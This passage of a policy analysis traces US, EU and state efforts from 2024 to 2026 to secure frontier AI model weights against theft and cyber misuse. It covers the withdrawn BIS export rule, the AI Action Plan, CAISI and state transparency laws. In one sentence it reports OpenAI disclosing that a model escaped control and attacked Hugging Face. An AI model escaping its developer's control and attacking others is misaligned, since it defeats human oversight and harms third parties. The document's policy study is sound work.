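BIS began its case for the rule by citing a February 2024 ODNI threat assessment. According to that assessment, AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, "support powerful offensive cyber operations", and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance.

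BIS elaborated on only the second of these four dangers. It described a model that helps an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon by supplying protocols and solving problems along the way, and cited a Department of Homeland Security report on such weapons. It gave no comparable example for cyber operations at that point and cited no test of any model's hacking ability.

BIS cited cyberattacks twice more in explaining why the weights themselves need control. It first said that developers build in safeguards that help to stop a model assisting with "nuclear, chemical, biological, or cyber weapons", and that these are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. Later, in justifying control over foreign-made weights, it said that malicious actors with direct access could, for example, obtain instructions for chemical or biological weapons or develop AI agents "capable of conducting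 advanced cyberattacks", giving the two dangers equal standing.

Offensive cyber capability is therefore one of several grounds for this control, whereas it was not a ground for NSM-25's provisions on theft. BIS supported it with less detail than biological and chemical weapons. It also had no effect on the rule's design, since BIS could have deleted every reference to cyberattacks without changing the threshold, the list of countries or the security conditions. The control list already had an entry for systems specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", but a general-purpose model would probably not meet that description, and BIS did not write a similar test for weights.

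The American lead in AI was the main reason for protection in NSM-25, but BIS used it largely as an argument for leniency, since American developers might need to build computing clusters abroad and store their models there to serve foreign customers.

### Who could receive the weights

Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. The outcome depended mainly on where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered. BIS listed 18 favoured places besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. For companies based anywhere else, BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

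The explanatory text is inconsistent about how BIS would treat applications involving weights. In one passage BIS announced a presumption of denial for all of them. In another it promised a presumption of approval for the listed places. The law-firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* also describes a presumption of approval for those places. Under the regulation itself, the presumption of denial applies only to recipients based outside them.

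Companies based in the favoured places could often avoid the licence through an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It let them receive weights in any country except Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China, as long as they stored the weights in a secure facility.

BIS did not require a licence under this rule for two other forms of access. Foreign customers could keep using a model over the internet, because the developer still held the weights. A developer based in the United States or another favoured place could also let permanent staff of any nationality work with the weights. This spared companies a great deal of disruption, but it meant the licence requirement did little to guard against disloyal insiders at home.

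### Conditions for storage abroad

The secure facility had to meet three paragraphs of conditions, which BIS had written for foreign data centres.

The first sets a baseline. The operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, as well as some further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year and make the result available to BIS. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

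The second required the operator to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, and to set and enforce a maximum output rate for every interface to them. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months at its permitted rate, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-reviewed set of functions, such as answering queries.

For a one-terabyte model, six months corresponds to this rate:

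10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 63 kilobytes per second

At four bytes per token, that is about 16,000 tokens per second, so a busy public service would have exceeded the threshold. RAND's example for SL4, a limit of 5% of the weights a year, is 40 times stricter and applies to all continuous connections together. BIS's figure was also a trigger for closer control, not a cap. The conditions use several of RAND's ideas but none of its security levels, and do not specify which class of attacker the defences must stop.

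The third paragraph required the operator to vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a restricted country, and run an insider-threat programme.

These conditions applied only to weights held abroad. They did not require a developer to fix poor security for the same weights stored in the United States, because an export rule takes effect when something crosses a border or changes hands overseas.

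### A data centre in Poland

Suppose that an American developer had trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wanted to run it near Warsaw for European customers. Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union but was not on BIS's list. The developer would have faced these steps:

1. **Classify the model.** The developer would compare the model with the best open one, using BIS's guidance, or ask BIS for a ruling. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations in January 2025, so the control would have applied.
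2. **Identify the recipient.** If the developer or an American cloud company ran the site, the exception was available. If a Polish company was to hold the weights, the developer needed a licence and would probably not have got one.
3. **Secure the site.** From January 2026, the operator would have had to meet the three paragraphs of conditions and pass the annual assessment.
4. **Obtain the chips.** These needed their own authorisation. An American cloud company with BIS's broadest approval could install no more than 7% of its AI computing power in Poland and no more than 25% outside the favoured places, and it had to keep at least half in the United States.
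5. **Keep records.** The developer would have had to document its use of the exception.

The developer could instead have left the weights in the United States and served its Polish customers over the internet, without taking any of these steps.

The process would have addressed several weaknesses in the earlier US measures by legally binding the exporter, setting standards that a data centre could fail, and having an outsider check whether it met them.

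### Executive Order 14141

The day before BIS's rule appeared in print, Biden issued an order on data centres in the United States. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14141, required the Departments of Defense and Energy to identify at least three federal sites each, if possible, by 28 February 2025. The departments would lease the sites to private companies, which were to have frontier AI data centres running there by the end of 2027.

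The order tied these projects to security. Its first guiding principle called for safeguards to improve "the cyber, supply-chain, and physical security" of the laboratories that develop, store or use powerful AI. It defined both "model weight" and "lab-security measures". The measures cover theft and sabotage, as they include steps against unauthorised access to a data centre's information and against threats to its operation.

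Companies would have signed contracts with the department that managed the land. A contract could make security a condition of the lease, which would have given the government some influence over private developers without a new statute. The influence would have extended only to developers who wanted federal land.

Biden said he was concerned that adversaries might gain access to powerful future systems and use them against the American military and national security. He listed cybersecurity among the fields where AI matters to national security, alongside logistics, military capabilities and intelligence analysis, but the order's opening sections do not mention offensive cyber operations. They treat evaluating dangerous capabilities as further work, separate from securing laboratories. A data centre qualified as "frontier" if it could produce a model near the state of the art in performance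 or computation, so this definition did not depend on cyber capability either.

### Objections to the diffusion framework

BIS invited public comments on the framework until 15 May 2025, but the new administration's objections prevailed. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations.

The list of favoured places helps explain the diplomatic complaint, since it left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, as well as Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. BIS had said that it chose places whose governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared interests. Other governments could give security assurances, which could double the number of chips their countries were allowed to import. However, a Polish company that wanted weights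 would still face the presumption of denial.

BIS could partly answer the charge that the rule stifled innovation, because the control on weights covered only the most advanced closed models, did not restrict internet access to them, and gave companies months to prepare. The administration objected to the whole framework, including its limits on chips, so its complaint is little evidence of how burdensome the rules on weights would have been on their own.

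*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the opposite criticism, that the framework's exemptions made its control on weights largely symbolic. It adds that the threshold was roughly double the training computation of the most advanced models at the time. This point is weaker, because BIS said it was aiming at the next generation of models. BIS considered a control on existing models pointless, since their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

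The exemption for published weights is harder to defend, because it fits poorly with a fear of cyberattack. BIS judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, partly because they were less powerful than the best closed models and helped researchers develop defences against dangers such as cyberattacks. That is a good reason to exempt existing open models, but it does not apply if a leading developer publishes its newest model. Under the rule, a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one firm in Warsaw could have posted them online for everyone.

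### Withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it. The department planned to formalise the decision in the Federal Register and issue a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the department gave no timetable and did not say what the new rule would contain.

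Entry 4E091 could remain in the regulations for a time with no practical effect, because an instruction not to enforce a regulation does not remove its text. The security conditions for weights had been due to take effect eight months after the announcement, so they never applied to anyone. On the day of the announcement, BIS also issued guidance on Huawei's chips and on chips used to train AI models, returning its attention to hardware, which it had controlled since 2022.

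Executive Order 14141 lasted slightly longer, until 23 July 2025, when Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14318, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The new order directed the Commerce Department to support qualifying projects with measures such as loans, grants and tax incentives. By then the administration was moving towards voluntary partnership with AI developers.

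The US government used export powers again in June 2026, in a short-lived order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Unlike the framework, the order applied to specific models instead of a level of computation, restricted access to the models as well as possession of their weights, and was based specifically on concern about cyber capability.

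## The US move to voluntary partnership in 2025

By the end of July 2025, President Trump's administration had abandoned Biden's binding measures on weights and data centres but still shared much of the concern behind them. Officials still wanted to test frontier models for cyber capability and help developers prevent theft, but they relied on the companies' cooperation to do both.

### A new policy and a renamed institute

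Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after rescinding Executive Order 14110. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review all agency actions taken under the rescinded order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

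The order mentions neither cyberattacks nor weights, but its review clause affected earlier work on both. The clause covered the proposed reporting rule and arguably NSM-25. The memorandum's tasks on foreign spying and cyber tests still formally remained in effect while the new administration developed its own approach.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the tasks he gave CAISI included much of the institute's old work:

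- **Testing.** CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- **Foreign models.** It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the latter.
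- **Standards.** It would help write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- **Coordination.** It would develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
- **Diplomacy.** It would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Cyber capability therefore remained a reason to test models. Biden had also wanted tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the creation of other dangerous models. Lutnick mentioned neither, perhaps because he did not consider those risks "demonstrable". He also did not mention weight theft, although the guidelines on AI security could cover it. The institute's draft guidance on misuse had advised developers to base their security on how dangerous a model was, and Lutnick neither endorsed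 nor rejected that advice.

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) found the statement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to keep standards from limiting innovators. The two promises are compatible if the standards are voluntary, since companies can then ignore them. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presents the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, which seems right for cyber testing.

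### The security passages of the AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. The archived text, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three parts, or "pillars", on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Four passages bear on cyber capability or theft:

| Passage | Pillar | Agencies named | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI innovations | Innovation | Defense Department, Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI, intelligence agencies | Work with leading developers so that companies can protect their innovations |
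| High-security data centres | Infrastructure | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST (including CAISI) | Write new technical standards with industry |
| Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Infrastructure | DHS, CAISI, Office of the National Cyber Director | Share information about AI threats and issue guidance |
| Evaluating frontier models | Diplomacy and security | CAISI, with agencies expert in cyber and other weapons risks | Test models in partnership with their developers |

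None of these passages sets a deadline, a capability threshold or a security level such as RAND's. Their recommendations are addressed to federal agencies, and a developer that declined to take part would not break any rule.

**Protection from theft.** The White House wanted agencies to help companies protect "AI innovations" from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". These innovations presumably include model weights, though the plan mentions weights only when discussing open models, where it explains that academic researchers often need access to them. Janet Egan took the passage to cover weights in *Noteworthy* (2025), a collection of notes on the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The stated reason for protection is "maintaining American leadership in AI", much as in NSM-25. The passage refers to cyber actors as people who might steal a model, and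 the White House did not discuss what they could do with a stolen one.

The proposed standards would make data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies resistant to "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The White House justified this by saying that these systems will probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data. RAND describes the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop in similar terms, although the White House did not refer to RAND's levels.

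A secure government data centre would not protect the developer's own copy of the weights. Bill Anderson-Samways of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed that contractors supplying these agencies should also have to train and fine-tune their models in secure data centres. This would protect the weights during development too, but only for models intended for defence or intelligence use.

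In the passage on critical infrastructure, the White House expected AI to become more useful for both cyber offence and defence as its coding ability improved. Its response was to help the operators of power grids and similar systems defend themselves. In the passage on evaluation, it warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It argued that because America was ahead, the risks in American models were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future".

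That argument supports testing, since the results would give defenders time to prepare. Its implications for weight security are less clear. If adversaries will soon build similar models themselves, protecting American weights only delays them. However, stealing the weights would give adversaries those capabilities sooner and leave defenders less time to prepare. The government could therefore have used the same argument to justify stronger protection, but did not.

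### Two concerns that the plan leaves separate

The passages on protection and evaluation do not refer to each other. The White House came closest to connecting them in the plan's introduction, reproduced by CNAS, where it called for preventing advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". This wording mentions misuse and theft together, but it does not present theft as a route to misuse or mention cyberattacks.

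The agencies could still have linked model testing to security help themselves, because CAISI has a role in both. If its tests showed that a model was unusually good at writing exploits, CAISI could have asked the Defense Department to help that model's developer first. But the White House did not tell CAISI to use test results this way, and the developer could have refused the help.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House was willing to attach conditions to federal money. It wanted to require every institution that received federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA that screen orders and customers, and to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommended that the government contract only with developers of large language models who ensured that their systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". The plan did not recommend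 making weight security a condition of the same contracts, although the government could have done so.

Federal land gave the government similar leverage, and Biden had tied leases for data centres to the security of AI laboratories. The new plan also recommended making federal land available, but the security conditions in that passage bar foreign adversaries' technology from American AI infrastructure. They would reduce the risk of a hidden backdoor in the equipment but would not stop an employee from copying the weights.

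The White House proposed selling allies packages of American chips, models and software in deals that met "U.S.-approved security requirements". These requirements could have replaced some of the storage conditions in the withdrawn export rule, but the plan does not describe them. Onni Aarne, a consultant to IAPS, pointed out that the export programme was not directly connected to export controls.

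### Support for open-weight models

The White House also promised a "supportive environment" for open-weight models and left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer". It argued that start-ups could use these models without depending on a supplier, and that companies and governments could run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere. It saw "geostrategic value" in having the world build on American open models.

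The freedom to publish weights is hard to reconcile with protecting them to prevent cyberattacks, as it was under Biden's export rule. CAISI could test a dangerous model before release if the developer agreed, but the White House gave it no power to delay publication.

The freedom to release weights openly fits with treating them as property, but only partly with preserving the American lead. The plan warns against adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", which an open release allows. The White House evidently thought the influence gained from open models outweighed this drawback.

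Some analysts agreed. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called open-weight AI a national security imperative and supported letting developers decide how open to be. Caleb Withers, writing for CNAS, observed that Chinese open models led American ones in capability and use, and thought closing that gap should be the priority. An American open model that only matched the Chinese ones would give attackers little they could not already download.

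That defence does not extend to the most capable closed models, so the government would still need a rule for when a model is too capable to publish. Withers noted that the plan arguably left room for future restrictions, as NTIA had in 2024. But NTIA had also recommended collecting evidence and setting thresholds for action. The new plan's only task for NTIA on open models was to bring people together to promote their use by small and medium-sized businesses.

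### Help or mandates

Most security specialists who commented on the plan welcomed the offer to help developers but disagreed about whether help would be enough.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) praises the evaluations and the attention to laboratory security in separate list items. Bullock considers protecting weights and algorithmic secrets from China a crucial national security task and says that AI companies are not yet equipped to do it. Bullock does not call for a mandate, but stresses that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency work.

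IAPS staff were also enthusiastic about the plan, but several wanted more. Christopher Covino proposed a federal programme to share threat intelligence, specialist teams to test companies' defences, and faster declassification of relevant intelligence. He also wanted clear roles for CISA and the NSA, which the White House had not named in the passage on protecting innovations. Jenny Marron noted that the three executive orders Trump signed alongside the plan were all about promoting or accelerating AI, and asked whether the security recommendations would get one too. She thought agencies short of money and staff might neglect the recommendations without orders. Cara Labrador wanted federal legislation to guard against model theft and sabotage and to encourage developers to put security first without stifling innovation.

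Egan argued that government help would fill an important gap because private companies lack the intelligence they need to defend themselves against sophisticated states. She added that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed". She also wanted the government to help data centre owners and operators, who may hold copies of other companies' weights.

Supporters of the voluntary approach feared that regulation would slow the industry. One supporter quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, contrasted the plan with European regulation and praised its approach, in which government would find where it could help and otherwise "get out of the way". R Street favoured "flexible, risk-based solutions" because new technology and its risks are hard to manage with fixed rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, later told Congress that wealthy companies were best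 able to cope with many different state laws. His argument applies less to a single federal rule on weight security, which would mostly affect the few wealthy companies that train frontier models.

Much of the disagreement depends on why companies' security is weak. If they want to stop foreign intelligence services but don't know how, secret intelligence, technical advice and government testing should help a great deal. If they know what to do but find it too expensive, advice won't change their decision. Nevo's argument about companies' incentives supports the second explanation. A mandate could reduce the competitive disadvantage of spending on security, at least among American companies, because they would all have to spend.

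Both explanations are probably true at different levels of security. Developers already know how to reduce the number of employees who can copy the weights, so the government could require that immediately. Protection against the most capable states depends partly on hardware that nobody has built. If a law required that protection now, developers would have to either break the law or stop development, so government-funded research would have to come first. Anderson-Samways therefore called on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work on secure AI hardware and supply chains.

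A voluntary programme also needs capable agencies. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported in July 2025 that CAISI had struggled as NIST lost AI and cyber researchers, and that layoffs at CISA could make new projects harder. A mandate would need officials too, but the government could require companies to pay outside assessors for much of the checking, as the withdrawn export rule would have done.

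### What agencies had done by August 2026

The House Science Committee examined the plan at a hearing on 14 January 2026. Its briefing paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), reports new funding for research and for open models built for science, but still describes the high-security data-centre standards only as a recommendation. The three executive orders signed with the plan covered ideological bias in models the government buys, exports of American AI, and permits for data centres.

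The government had made more progress with evaluations. At the hearing recorded in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, praised CAISI's report from the previous autumn on the national security implications of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also called AI-enabled cyberattacks a growing threat and wanted Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. Zoe Lofgren, the full committee's senior Democrat, complained that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI".

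Kratsios was the only witness. In his written testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), he gave the plan's three main priorities as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He did not mention the security of AI companies, model weights or tests for cyber capability. When Obernolte asked about CAISI, Kratsios replied that it should concentrate on standards, which he described as NIST's strength.

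By July 2026, Kratsios was emphasising testing. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that he told the committee CAISI needed more money to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. CAISI had received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, although IAPS had counted 17 references to it in the plan. Obernolte thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte was using AI cyber capability as a reason to fund tests, and the incident did not involve the theft of OpenAI's weights.

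The most complete public audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers the period to 27 August 2026. It lists seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partly implemented, nine as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify from public information. An agency could meet its generous standard for completion by publishing a document or announcing a programme, whether or not anything changed as a result.

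On model testing, the audit cites CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. All three are Chinese open-weight models, so their weights need no protection from theft, but the results give agencies a baseline for judging how much capability the theft of a closed model would add. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies were using CAISI's findings in purchasing, critical infrastructure or other decisions.

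NIST had also published an initial draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, which analyses threats and security gaps and offers what the audit calls basic recommendations. The draft is still far from a standard for resisting the most capable states. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by then but had not publicly chosen any export packages, so the security requirements for models sent to allies remained untested.

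According to the audit, NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, directed agencies to form security partnerships with private companies. The White House had recommended such cooperation in the plan more than ten months earlier. Agencies may have begun helping developers before the memorandum without announcing it, since defence and intelligence officials would have good reason to keep the details secret. If Anthropic received such help, it did not close the security gap that the company acknowledged in August 2026.

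## Laws that require developers to secure weights, 2025 to 2026

The European Union and three American states gave developers legal duties on security, while the Trump administration offered them help. Congress also passed AI security provisions in December 2025, but addressed them to the Pentagon and the NSA.

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish their security practices and then follow what they have published. A company that protects its weights badly can meet the duty to publish by describing its practices accurately. The EU requires adequate protection, so such a company would have to improve its security. The EU's code of practice sets out much of what adequate protection involves.

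### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries such risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in American rules. The Act's code of practice has a safety and security chapter, whose drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, they warned that the threshold might soon stop serving its purpose.

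The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act's mandatory duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

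Cyber offence is one of four systemic risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess. The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can pose this risk by making attacks much easier for newcomers or by greatly increasing the damage that capable attackers can do.

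Signatories must protect their models and the machines that hold them so that the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised access or release remain acceptable. Each developer first sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop, which must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer must also consider what the model can do now and what it is likely to be able to do later. If tests show that a model is very good at writing exploits, the developer has to consider whether intelligence agencies will want it.

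The developer must then take the security measures listed in an appendix, or use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Among other things, it has to:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- stop staff from copying the weights to devices the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit;
- restrict access to authorised people and software, and review that access at least every six months;
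- check the background of people who could reach the weights;
- test its defences, including through outside security reviews.

Many of these measures resemble RAND's, but the final code does not require any of RAND's security levels, though an earlier draft apparently did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based a template safety framework on the third draft, and that template called for measures "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". In its August 2025 template, METR (2025) replaced this with a call for robust measures designed to protect against threat actors. The practical difference may be small, because insiders and non-state outsiders are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. But developers can now argue that their defences would stop these attackers even if they don't match RAND's list.

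The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Like the withdrawn American export rule, this exemption is based on marginal risk, and it has the same weakness if companies compare only general ability.

The code lets developers stop protecting a model's weights once they publish them. But they must judge the model's systemic risks acceptable before putting it on the market, so they can't avoid the duty to secure weights by publishing a model that would be too dangerous if stolen. This requirement follows the Seoul commitments. The code makes the clearest legal connection between cyber capability and weight security, although the three other systemic risks create the same duty.

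The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it could request information, demand access to models or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 the Commission could not yet use these powers over them.

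### Three similar state laws

New York and Illinois adopted much of the text of California's SB 53 in their own laws. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The duty concerning weights applies only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Law | Signed | Duty on weights begins | Main enforcer | Maximum penalty |
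|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

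Few models were above the computing threshold in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also thinks the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which would include every major frontier developer worldwide.

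Each large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten topics that the framework must cover under the California law, including how the company keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports almost identical wording in the New York law. None of the three laws specifies how capable an attacker the company has to stop, or sets a minimum list of measures.

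The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

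The definition can cover theft because it includes the word "storage". If a company keeps its weights on a poorly protected server and a thief could use them to cause such a disaster, storing them that way may itself create a catastrophic risk. Cyberattack is therefore one of the legal reasons to protect the weights, alongside weapons and loss of control.

The cyberattack part of the definition covers only attacks that the model carries out by itself, whereas the weapons part also covers help that the model gives to people. If a hacker uses a stolen model to find flaws and write exploits but directs each step of the attack, the cyberattack part does not apply, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

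The single-incident requirement excludes more. Suppose a gang steals a model and uses it to run 1,000 ransomware attacks without supervision, each costing the victim $5 million. The damage totals $5 billion, but unless a court treats the attacks as one incident, none comes near the threshold. Much of the harm that governments expect from AI-assisted hacking would come from many separate attacks like these.

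The Illinois definition is stricter than the EU's exemption about what counts as already available. Developers may disregard information that people can get in a substantially similar form from a public source other than another foundation model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion merely because an open-weight model already gives attackers the same information.

Developers in Illinois must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The theft of weights counts on its own only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and kept it for later use, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. California's law has the same condition. By contrast, signatories to the European code should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving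 their model, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it.

### Publication without a minimum standard

New York considered a stronger law, the RAISE Act. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) describes the version the legislature first passed. It would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. A court could have found a company's security unreasonable regardless of what the company had published about it.

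Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought the act into line with California's. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The complaint was fair, since a developer cannot easily tell in advance what a court will consider reasonable. The legislature responded by requiring publication rather than by naming the attackers a company has to stop or the measures it has to take.

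New York may still move closer to a standard, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules. The department has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it may seek a similar role in AI.

A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. In Illinois, a company that promises to let only 20 employees copy the weights breaks the law if it gives that access to 200. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the company can lower its own standard, for example by raising the limit to 200. It must then publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and the act does not give the state power to reject the change.

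This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, such as "appropriate access controls", because detailed ones give them more ways to be found in violation. In either case, the fines are too small to influence many decisions about security spending. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the laws treat as large.

Developers may also redact their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity, so the section on weights may be among the least informative. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

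Illinois reduces this problem by requiring an outside audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. From 2028, the auditor gets unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports any material departure from the act's requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The state receives a redacted report. However, the auditor checks compliance with the act, which sets no minimum level of security, so an auditor could find that a company had broken a promise to encrypt its weights but couldn't find a company in violation for never making that promise.

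The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing annual statements about their ownership and contacts. The framework requirement begins a year later, and it lets each company decide which safeguards to adopt. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* overstates this duty and dates it too early, describing the act as requiring developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027.

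The case for this approach is that legislators would struggle to write a good list of security measures and keep it current. RAND warned against treating its security levels as a compliance regime. A published framework lets outsiders compare companies' practices, and a company can improve its defences without waiting for a new law. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that Congress could let agencies formally set standards and update them. That would keep technical details out of statutes, but the agencies would need enough security experts, and CAISI has had difficulty recruiting them.

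### What Congress enacted

The U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* became law on 18 December 2025. Congress passes this act each year to set military policy, and often adds AI provisions to it. Three sections deal with AI security, but none creates a general duty for frontier developers to secure their weights.

Section 1513 could have the greatest effect. AGORA's archived text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI that the Pentagon acquires, then write them into contract rules. The section explicitly covers model weights, source code, training data and development methods. It applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the technology, so it could arguably cover the developer's own copy of the weights as well as the copy on a military network.

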